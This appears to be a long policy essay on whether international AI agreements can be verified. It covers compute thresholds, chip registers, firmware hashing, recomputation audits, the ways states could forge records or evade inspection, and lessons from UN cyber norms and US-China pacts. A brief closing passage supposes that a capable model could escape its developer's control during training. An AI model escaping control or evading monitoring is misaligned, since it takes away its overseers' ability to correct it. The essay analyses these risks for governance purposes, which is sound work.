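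The researchers do not expect AI agreements to reach the same level. They think states could more easily agree to report on their most advanced models, and to accept checks that begin automatically under agreed conditions, than to give inspectors deep access to the systems or their training data.

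## Whether the argument holds for AI models trained on specialised chips

A finished AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to a question or instruction. Anyone who has the file can copy and hide it, so a treaty that limited how many of these files a state could own would have the same problems as a cap on exploits.

Most plans for verifying an AI treaty therefore deal with how developers make the file. During training, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its weights a little after each batch. A few programmers with laptops can write an exploit, but developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres.

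Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a treaty bans any run of 10^26 operations or more, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 43 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. The developer also needs a building, a grid connection and thousands of servers, and a rival has some chance of noticing these from outside. The premise that code shows no outward sign of its existence therefore doesn't hold for a training run this large, although it does hold for a finished model.

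### How inspectors could check a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

1. Did the declared chips do the work that their owner reported?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the same chips do any other large job that the owner left out?
4. Does the state have other large collections of chips that it has not declared?

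A state that wants to cheat will look for what inspectors are worst at checking, so a verification system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

Inspectors would first find out how many chips exist and who has them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking each chip from the factory. (Chinchilla is a language model.) In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with circuits fine enough for efficient training. Monitors could film the key machines in each plant and count what comes out, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. When a chip reached its final owner, a register would record the owner's name and the chip's serial number. Inspectors would later pick chips from the register at random and ask to see them, which would expose owners who had secretly resold theirs.

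Each state would then declare its large data centres and the work they do. Rivals can use satellites and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites, since a large data centre needs power and cooling equipment. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

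Inside a declared site, inspectors could install power meters and compare the readings with the work the owner reports. If a site uses 40 megawatts and the declared work accounts for only 10, the chips are probably also doing something else. Unrelated work in the same building would make the readings harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) surveyed such methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its 2025 version proposes that states build separate data centres for AI and keep them off sensitive military bases, and rates both measures as highly feasible within one or two years.

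Shavit proposed finding out what the chips did by changing their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The firmware would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and record a short fingerprint of them, called a hash. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would later collect the hash. The owner could not predict these moments, so it could not swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

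A hash does not show how the owner produced the weights, so the owner would also keep a record of the whole run: the data in order, the settings, and versions of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would pick a few short stretches. For each one, they would start from a saved version, feed in the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved version. The match would not be exact, because chips introduce tiny random differences. If the record passes these tests and fits the hash from the chip, inspectors can use it to work out how many operations the run took.

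The technique's weak point is forgery. Researchers have already found ways to fool an earlier form of it, which was designed to prove who had trained a model. A government might also spend more on forging a record than it spent on the training. Shavit left open how to design a forgery-proof version, but pointed out that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction q of a country's chips took part in a banned run, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss it is

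(1 − q)^n

Suppose the country has a million chips and 29,000 of them were used in the run, so that q is 0.029. Eighty inspections then give a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of those 29,000. This assumes that every chip used in the run saved a copy. Shavit's own formula allows for chips that happened not to, but this makes little difference. If each chip saves one copy every ten days on average, about 95 percent will have saved at least one within 30 days.

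Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Inspectors who wanted a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of about 10^25 operations within a month, among ten million chips, would need to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

### What exists and what is missing

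No government could run this whole system today. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Its deliberately pessimistic assumptions were that developers could spread training over many small sites, that training methods might improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work.

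In a footnote, the Oxford researchers accept the pessimistic view of agreements on making cyber weapons. Their optimism about AI therefore rests on the chips, not on a general belief that inspectors can verify software.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on the last three with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. The researchers expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

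| Task | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Serial numbers, and some tracking for export controls | A register that rivals trust, and the location of many chips already sold |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, interviews | A dependable way to find small sites |
| Recording work inside the chip | Security features on some leading chips | Features that withstand a government with physical control of the chip |
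| Watching from outside the chip | Small pilots | Sensors and network devices that both sides have vetted and can install widely |
| Repeating samples of the work | Early techniques and small pilots | Protection against forged records, and a computing site that both sides trust |

Shavit's plan relied on features inside the chip, but Harack and colleagues had more confidence in devices outside it. A new chip feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Rivals would also worry that it had a hidden purpose, and nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A network device can be simpler, and the two sides could manufacture it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might build and deploy some of these devices after only several months of focused work, but saw many unanswered questions about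 the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale.

By the second half of 2026 engineers were testing parts of the system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which combines network devices with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Both companies develop these tools, so they have an interest in sounding hopeful. Amodo's rack also holds only a very small fraction of 29,000 chips. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

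The history of nuclear verification suggests that governments should start verifying AI treaties before the tools are perfect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification system in each of three areas: the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. Each had grown out of a weaker system, and these weaker systems had missed serious violations. Baker therefore recommends setting up an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that governments could quickly expand.

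This is sensible advice about institutions, but only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, so their record cannot show that chip logs will work. Baker also admits that governments are probably less willing to pay for verifying AI than nuclear weapons, because they treat AI security as a lower priority.

### Secrets inside the data centre

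According to the cyber argument, inspectors can detect cheating only by entering a state's networks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods of verifying AI agreements by the access they require. Some need little or none, some need the suspected state's permission, and some depend on rules about advanced hardware. A rival can look for large data centres from outside, but it needs access to the site, or reliable records from it, to learn what the chips did. The premise is therefore partly true for AI, but the necessary access is much narrower because inspectors can ignore most of a government's computers.

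Inspection also does less damage to a model than to an exploit, because a model that writes good software will still do so after inspectors have tested it. The main danger is theft, because a rival that copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and the training methods and data are also valuable.

Engineers are trying to let inspectors test this material without seeing it. One method is confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already support. The owner supplies its encrypted model, the inspectors supply their encrypted tests, and both sides agree in advance on the program that will run the tests on the model. The hardware runs only that program and releases only the result. If the result is a simple pass or fail, it can leak very little information.

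The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this for confidential safety tests with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. But Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break existing versions. A government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to work on them.

Alternatively, the two sides could build and guard a neutral data centre. The owner would bring its records there, and hashes collected earlier would show whether the records were the originals. Inspectors would run their tests inside and take out only the verdict. Harack and colleagues think both approaches are promising but expect neither to protect secrets perfectly.

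Governments might also want to hide where their data centres are, but these locations are probably no more sensitive than those of nuclear weapons. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

Military data centres are harder to verify because the chips that train AI models might also process intelligence or help plan operations. Vaynman and Volpe's worry that any adequate inspection would reveal too much applies well here. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while some form of monitoring continued. This might keep the location secret, but the inspectors' devices would still be close to secret work.

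Developers may accept more scrutiny than the cyber argument implies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But inviting evaluators is much less risky for a company than admitting a rival's inspectors is for a state.

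The premise that inspection must expose too much is therefore true of AI for now, since nobody has shown that any protection can withstand a determined government. Better engineering could make the premise false for AI, though not for exploits.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A register would be of little use if chips could easily leave it. Dodge and Hochberg cite several ways around American export controls as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing them.

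A treaty could deal with these leaks better than today's controls do. Smugglers benefit when nobody checks a chip after its first sale. With a register of chips, an inspector could ask the buyer to show the chip months after the sale. An importing government that had joined the treaty might also help find missing chips, although it might be hiding them itself.

Counting chips would not reveal violations on rented chips, because these stay where the register says they are. Inspectors would have to examine the work the chips did for the customer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and their governments to report violations on their own equipment. If one of them failed to report a violation it should have noticed, the others could treat this as a sign of complicity.

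Chips bought before the treaty are harder to monitor. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable even to locate some. Scientists also use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit's design leaves a gap by exempting some chips from logging until someone finds a reliable way to tell such work from training.

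How much this matters depends on the size of the forbidden run. At eight chips per server, 29,000 chips fill more than 3,600 servers. Smuggling and powering that many without anyone noticing would be a major operation. If 800 chips were enough, the cheater would need only 100 servers.

### Copied models and their later use

Limits on training come too late for a model that already exists. If its developer has published the weights, or a thief has stolen them, people can copy the file without a training run. Shavit accepts that such copying is undetectable and that the copies could run on consumer graphics chips. The cyber argument is correct here, because inspectors cannot confirm that a state has deleted its last copy. Stronger security at the developer may prevent a theft, and a treaty might require approval before publication, but neither can recall a file that is already public.

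Large-scale use still requires many chips. If a company serves a model to millions of people, or a government runs thousands of copies of one, inspectors can apply some of the same methods as for training. They can rerun a sample of recorded requests on the declared model and check whether the answers match. Amodo gives the example of proving that a company is using a particular model that has passed certain tests. A data centre's operator might also prove that its chips are only running a finished model, not training a new one.

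Small-scale use is much harder to check, because its power use can fall within a meter's margin of error and it involves few people who could become whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that chip features or network devices might eventually verify even small uses of a frontier model, provided that every copy of the weights stayed encrypted and ran only on monitored chips. These measures would not cover copies that had already escaped.

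Even a complete record of which model ran on which chips would not show what people were using the model for, since one model can do very different jobs, as Dodge and Hochberg point out. Inspectors could test samples of the requests, but they would have to read private or secret communications, or trust software to read them.

Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on these weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" one after five years of serious effort. Their optimism about data centres is therefore consistent with some of the earlier pessimism about military AI.

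### When the same result needs fewer chips

Progress in training methods is the most serious threat to a limit based on chips, because better methods produce a model of the same quality with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) used models' test results to estimate these gains at about sixfold a year. This is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

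The table below shows how a run that matches the model in the earlier example shrinks at that rate. Chip speed and run length stay the same, and the country is again assumed to have a million chips.

| | Chips for 100 days | Power | Random inspections for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 | 43 megawatts | 80 |
| One year later | 4,800 | 7 megawatts | 480 |
| Two years later | 800 | 1.2 megawatts | 2,900 |

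Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Inspecting 2,900 chips is still manageable, but only if the chips used to break the treaty are in the register. On satellite images, a site that draws 1.2 megawatts looks much like many other buildings. After a third year at the same rate, about 130 chips would be enough. The training run would then be much closer to being as hard to detect as the exploit on a laptop, and the premise that there is nothing to see from outside could become true of AI as well.

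Anthropic has provided evidence that this problem already exists. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods and argued that computing power was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models, even if its inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

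Lawmakers or negotiators could lower the limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. In the earlier example, a run of that size would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days, which is still within the range that Baker and colleagues want to monitor. But at sixfold progress a year, the reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress. Each further cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

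backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require. McCandlish's statement covered most of the year's Claude models and not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that one of the strongest had needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but the distinction is important. A limit may still catch the most capable models after it has begun to miss the ones just behind them.

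Frontier developers also remain large. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. McCandlish also said that computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. Developers need it for experiments and serving customers as well as for the final training run.

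This makes a frontier developer easy to find but a single training run harder to identify. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run with 29,000 chips costs about $140 million, roughly a third of one percent of what Anthropic would spend in a year at its recent rate. Inspectors would therefore need to know where a developer's chips are and also account for them very precisely.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes into making models more capable. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be good enough for their purpose, which is to shift most of a company's computing power away from such research. But 6 percent of Anthropic's annual spending would pay for about 17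 runs of the size in the example. To enforce a limit on individual runs, inspectors would also need the chip logs and recomputed samples.

How much such an error matters depends on what a hidden run could achieve. Shavit argues that missing a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences, because a model improves only slowly as its developer adds computing power. Shavit's calculations are therefore designed to catch runs of at least double the limit. Missile treaties similarly tolerate small counting errors, so the premise that states need to detect significant cheating does not require perfect accounting. But if a secret improvement in methods made a small run as powerful as a large one, governments could no longer use operation counts to tell which violations were significant.

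A treaty could limit what models can do instead of how many operations they take to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base common limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out the later stage, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical results on it, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would rather combine measures of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI performs. It also wants independent evaluators inside the companies.

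Such tests would measure the danger more directly than a count of chips, but they require more access and judgement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. Governments that agree on the number of chips can still disagree about whether a model trained on them is dangerous.

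Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to last. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so governments can understand them and prepare defences before others can build equivalent models cheaply. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict the production of AI chips and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better training methods. The researchers call this option costly, and it would require states to give up much more than a few very large training runs.

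## Rules on conduct in place of limits on capabilities

While governments disagreed about a treaty on cyber weapons, experts at the UN worked out more modest rules that restrict how a state uses its exploits but let it keep them. A state breaks such a rule only when it acts, for example by shutting down a foreign hospital's computers, whereas it would break a cap on stored exploits just by keeping an extra one on a laptop.

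A rule on conduct is easier to verify than a limit on capabilities because the victim holds much of the evidence. But the first sign of a breach may be the harm itself, whereas a state that sees its rival digging a new missile silo has months to respond. A conduct rule therefore has to work by deterrence, which requires someone to identify the culprit.

Let g be what a state gains by breaking the rule, a the chance that the victim identifies it and persuades others to act, and S the cost they then impose. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, the state will keep the rule if

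aS > g

If a breach is worth 20 to the attacker and the victim has an even chance of getting its accusation accepted, the penalty must exceed 40 to deter it. Better forensics raise that chance and tougher sanctions raise the penalty, and neither requires searching anyone's arsenal. But deterrence works only if the victim and its allies can still impose the penalty afterwards. They can after a theft of blueprints, but perhaps not after an attack that decides a war.

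### The expert reports of 2013 and 2015

The first GGE, which failed in 2005, disagreed about whether existing law covered hostile uses of information technology. In June 2013, experts from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States, settled part of that question. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations", applies to what states do with this technology. The group added that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts, and that sovereignty applies to computer infrastructure on a state's territory.

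This could satisfy both sides. The United States had argued since 2004 that existing law was enough, and Russia and China had long emphasised sovereignty. The experts also accepted much of the pessimists' case about cyber weapons, agreeing that the technology is dual-use, that attackers can easily conceal what they do, and that victims may struggle to identify them. They concluded that states needed a common understanding of acceptable behaviour, because without one a victim might blame the wrong country and retaliate.

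The next group had 20 members and went further. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends 11 norms of responsible state behaviour, which are voluntary, non-binding rules on how states should act in cyberspace. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report, and did so without a vote. A breach of some norms would be much easier to establish than a breach of others:

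| Norm (shortened) | How others might learn of a breach | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Do not unlawfully damage critical infrastructure | The victim's service fails | Who did it, and whether it was lawful |
| Do not attack another state's computer emergency teams | The team finds the intruder | Who did it |
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for wrongful acts | Investigators trace an attack to computers there | Whether the government knew |
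| Answer appropriate requests for help with attacks on infrastructure | The state that asked gets no reply | Whether the request was appropriate |
| Encourage people to report software flaws | Few reports reach software makers | How many flaws the government kept for itself |

The first norm covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", and according to the report, norms do not seek to prohibit anything the law otherwise allows. An army that cut the power to an enemy base in wartime could argue that it had complied. The last norm in the table comes close to limiting capabilities, because a government that reports a flaw will probably lose the ability to exploit it. But the norm says only that states should encourage reporting, and it doesn't set a number of flaws to report.

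### The agreement between Obama and Xi

Two months after the UN published the 2015 report, the United States and China made a much more specific promise. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Xi Jinping made the same promise in slightly different words, according to the Obama administration's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

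The summit's only joint document was about climate change. According to the Pacific Forum (2016), the two sides had negotiated common language on cyber issues in intense discussions beforehand. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* describes a high-level dialogue that would meet twice a year to review those answers. These arrangements let both governments raise complaints but did not provide for inspections.

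The United States gave up very little by making the promise. Obama said at the same news conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so even an unreliable Chinese promise was worth having in return. Both governments also remained free to steal secrets for national security.

That exception makes some breaches hard to recognise. Suppose hackers copy the wing design of an American company that builds both bombers and airliners. The theft is ordinary espionage if the Chinese air force studies the design, but China has broken its promise if a Chinese airliner manufacturer receives it. The American company's logs would look the same in both cases, so investigators would have to trace where the design went after it left the network.

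The best evidence on whether theft fell is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye. It followed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. The number of networks they broke into fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. John Carlin, a senior official at the US Justice Department, confirmed FireEye's findings.

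The agreement cannot have started this decline, which began in the middle of 2014. FireEye suspected three other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had published detailed accounts of Chinese hacking, beginning in February 2013 with FireEye's own report on one military unit. The American government had also begun to punish the hackers. It indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and authorised sanctions in April 2015, and a week before the summit Obama said that it was preparing further measures. In the condition above, the exposure raised a and the threat of sanctions raised S.

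Opinions differed on how important each cause of the decline was. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that Carlin pointed to the 2014 indictment. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought several causes had contributed, including the threat of sanctions.

Porter (2017), who worked for FireEye, gave the agreement more credit in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*. Porter wrote that thefts of American intellectual property declined steadily before the summit, then fell rapidly to almost nothing after it. Pressure quite possibly started the decline and the promise helped to complete it, but a single case with so many causes cannot establish this.

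The numbers also measure compliance only roughly, because they count all break-ins, including spying that the agreement allowed. FireEye sees mainly what happens to its customers, and Porter conceded that the hackers might have become stealthier. Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Their victims included semiconductor firms and an American healthcare company, according to Lawfare. An American official quoted by NDTV was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

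Later accusations were more serious. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign against companies in many countries, which it said had continued into that year. American officials said they were concerned that the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. The agreement may therefore have restrained China for only two or three years.

Porter drew a lesson from the case that still holds despite this disappointment. Private companies could tell who was behind the attacks, because a group that attacks many victims reuses some of its tools, servers and staff. Critics had expected the agreement to fail because nobody would be able to do this. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were FireEye customers, and Porter argued that theft on the old scale could not have gone on without any company noticing. Analysts disagreed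 much more about why hackers had taken something than about which country the hackers worked for.

This kind of checking works for theft because there are so many thefts that missing one hardly changes the overall trend. A state planning a single large attack would give investigators far less to compare.

### From a failed group to a permanent forum

At the UN, meanwhile, a new GGE worked through 2016 and 2017 but failed to agree on a report. Meyer (2018), a former Canadian ambassador who advises the foundation ICT4Peace, wrote that the immediate cause was a dispute over how international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The experts of 2013 had agreed that the law applies but had not agreed on what it requires. Meyer also wrote that worsening relations among the United States, Russia and China had made compromise harder.

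In 2018 Russia proposed an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. Its draft also included parts of the code of conduct it had promoted with China since 2011, such as a state's right to protect its "information space". The United States and its partners objected and proposed another small GGE. On 8 November the First Committee adopted both resolutions, which created two groups on the same subject. Meyer remarked that the American text largely resembled the ones Russia had written in earlier years.

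Both groups reached agreement in 2021. They reaffirmed the 11 norms, and the GGE added guidance on how to carry them out. A second open-ended group, with a mandate to develop further rules if necessary, met from 2021 to 2025. Delegations spoke more than 800 times on norms and related rules. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a UNIDIR chapter, describes how they kept returning to a disagreement over whether the existing norms were enough. Most of the states that spoke in 2023 thought they were and wanted everyone to put them into practice. Russia, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and a few others wanted new norms or a binding treaty.

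Several governments proposed norms on particular subjects, including artificial intelligence, but none of the proposals won general support. The group finished in July 2025 with a consensus report and no new norms. It only took note of a checklist of practical steps, but it agreed on a permanent successor. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls this agreement a major outcome because the UN had never had a standing body for the subject.

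The new forum, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles, each ending with a review conference, and takes all decisions by consensus (Global Partners Digital, 2026). The old dispute continued there unchanged. The European Union used the session to promote practical cooperation (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026), while Russia emphasised the need for legally binding agreements (namib.online, *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026).

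EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts that the forum will produce better crisis communication and shared interpretations of the existing norms, rather than new norms. A permanent body has no deadline to force a compromise, and the consensus rule gives every state a veto. States have already used a similar power to block 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, and a single objection was enough to exclude an applicant. Some of the excluded groups do research or run networks, so the forum may lack the kind of evidence that made Porter hopeful about private companies.

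### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of the norms can point out that no state has openly rejected them. Several countries have written them into national law, and Southeast Asian governments developed their own checklist for carrying them out. Russia submitted a review of how well its legislation complied with the norms.

The record of states' conduct is much worse. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but Russia denied involvement. If the charges are correct, Russia broke the norm on critical infrastructure within six months of helping to write it.

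Both camps at the UN agree that the norms have not stopped such attacks. Russia has argued that voluntary rules benefit only countries with advanced capabilities, and that states need binding ones. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the problem is that states do not comply with the existing rules.

The Western reply is stronger on this point. The infrastructure norm covers only acts that international law already forbids, so a treaty repeating it would add little to the attacker's obligations. It also wouldn't help investigators identify the attacker. It might make punishment easier to justify, which would raise S somewhat. But the 2015 promise between Obama and Xi, which was not a treaty, coincided for a time with a large fall in Chinese hacking, probably because China had reason to expect penalties.

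The Western position also has a weakness. Governments that insist on compliance with existing norms have to be willing to penalize those who break them and to accept scrutiny of their own operations. Russia also complains, self-interestedly but accurately, that a voluntary norm lets a powerful state keep every exploit it has.

### Military AI

Vaynman and Volpe doubted that states could limit military AI, and they too advised governments to manage how states use it instead.

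In February 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and it revised the text that November after talks with other governments. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it pledge to review AI weapons for compliance with international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their lives, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

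Most of these promises are about conduct, but they lack the main advantage of a conduct rule, which is that victims can detect violations. If an army fields a targeting program without testing it, no foreign victim finds out. Even after the program has struck the wrong building, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was careless testing, bad luck or a deliberate attack. To check the promise directly, inspectors would need the army's test records, which are about as secret as its software.

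The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version left this out, but Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over these decisions when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

Outsiders cannot check whether either side is keeping this commitment, and a breach might come to light only after a launch, when penalties would mean little. The commitment may still be fairly reliable, because neither leader has much reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without human approval. It would be least reliable if one side feared that a first strike could kill its leaders, since an automatic response might then look like protection.

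### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was to lead the American side. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public statements with the private talks.

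The visit did produce written commitments, but they don't restrict what either country may build or do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council published almost the same text a day later, with "AI" instead of "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

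The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and this time the most striking claims about AI were spoken rather than written. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) words the phrase slightly differently and adds that the United States had tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

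On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more specific (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). The Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

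| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's account |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Written, in separate but nearly identical texts |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remark |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions by AI | Bessent's remark on television |
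| November 2026 | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |

A spoken agreement can matter. The 2015 promise was also announced at a news conference, but officials had negotiated its wording first, and each leader stated it in front of the other. Only an American official has described the agreement on military decisions in these terms. The word "involved" is also very loose. If an officer switches on a warship's defensive guns and they then fire by themselves at incoming missiles, a lawyer could argue that the officer was involved in every shot or in none.

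If the two governments want a rule that others can recognise, they will have to say which decisions it covers and when a human must act. A requirement that an operator approve each strike on a person would be clear enough to train soldiers on, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Mittelsteadt's method of tracing every route to the trigger might help.

### When building the system is the danger

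A rule on use makes most sense when a weapon is harmless until somebody uses it. A stored exploit is harmless unless it leaks or someone steals it, but an advanced AI model may be dangerous before anyone decides to use it. Some researchers fear that a very capable model could escape its developer's control during training or testing. A developer might also use a new model privately to design a better one, and gain a lead that its rivals discover too late.

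In both cases, a rule that applies only after a harmful act does little good. If the model has escaped, the developer may be unable to undo the harm, and a penalty cannot deter an accident. If one state has gained an overwhelming lead, the others may no longer be able to punish it. S in the condition aS > g would then be close to zero, however good the evidence was.

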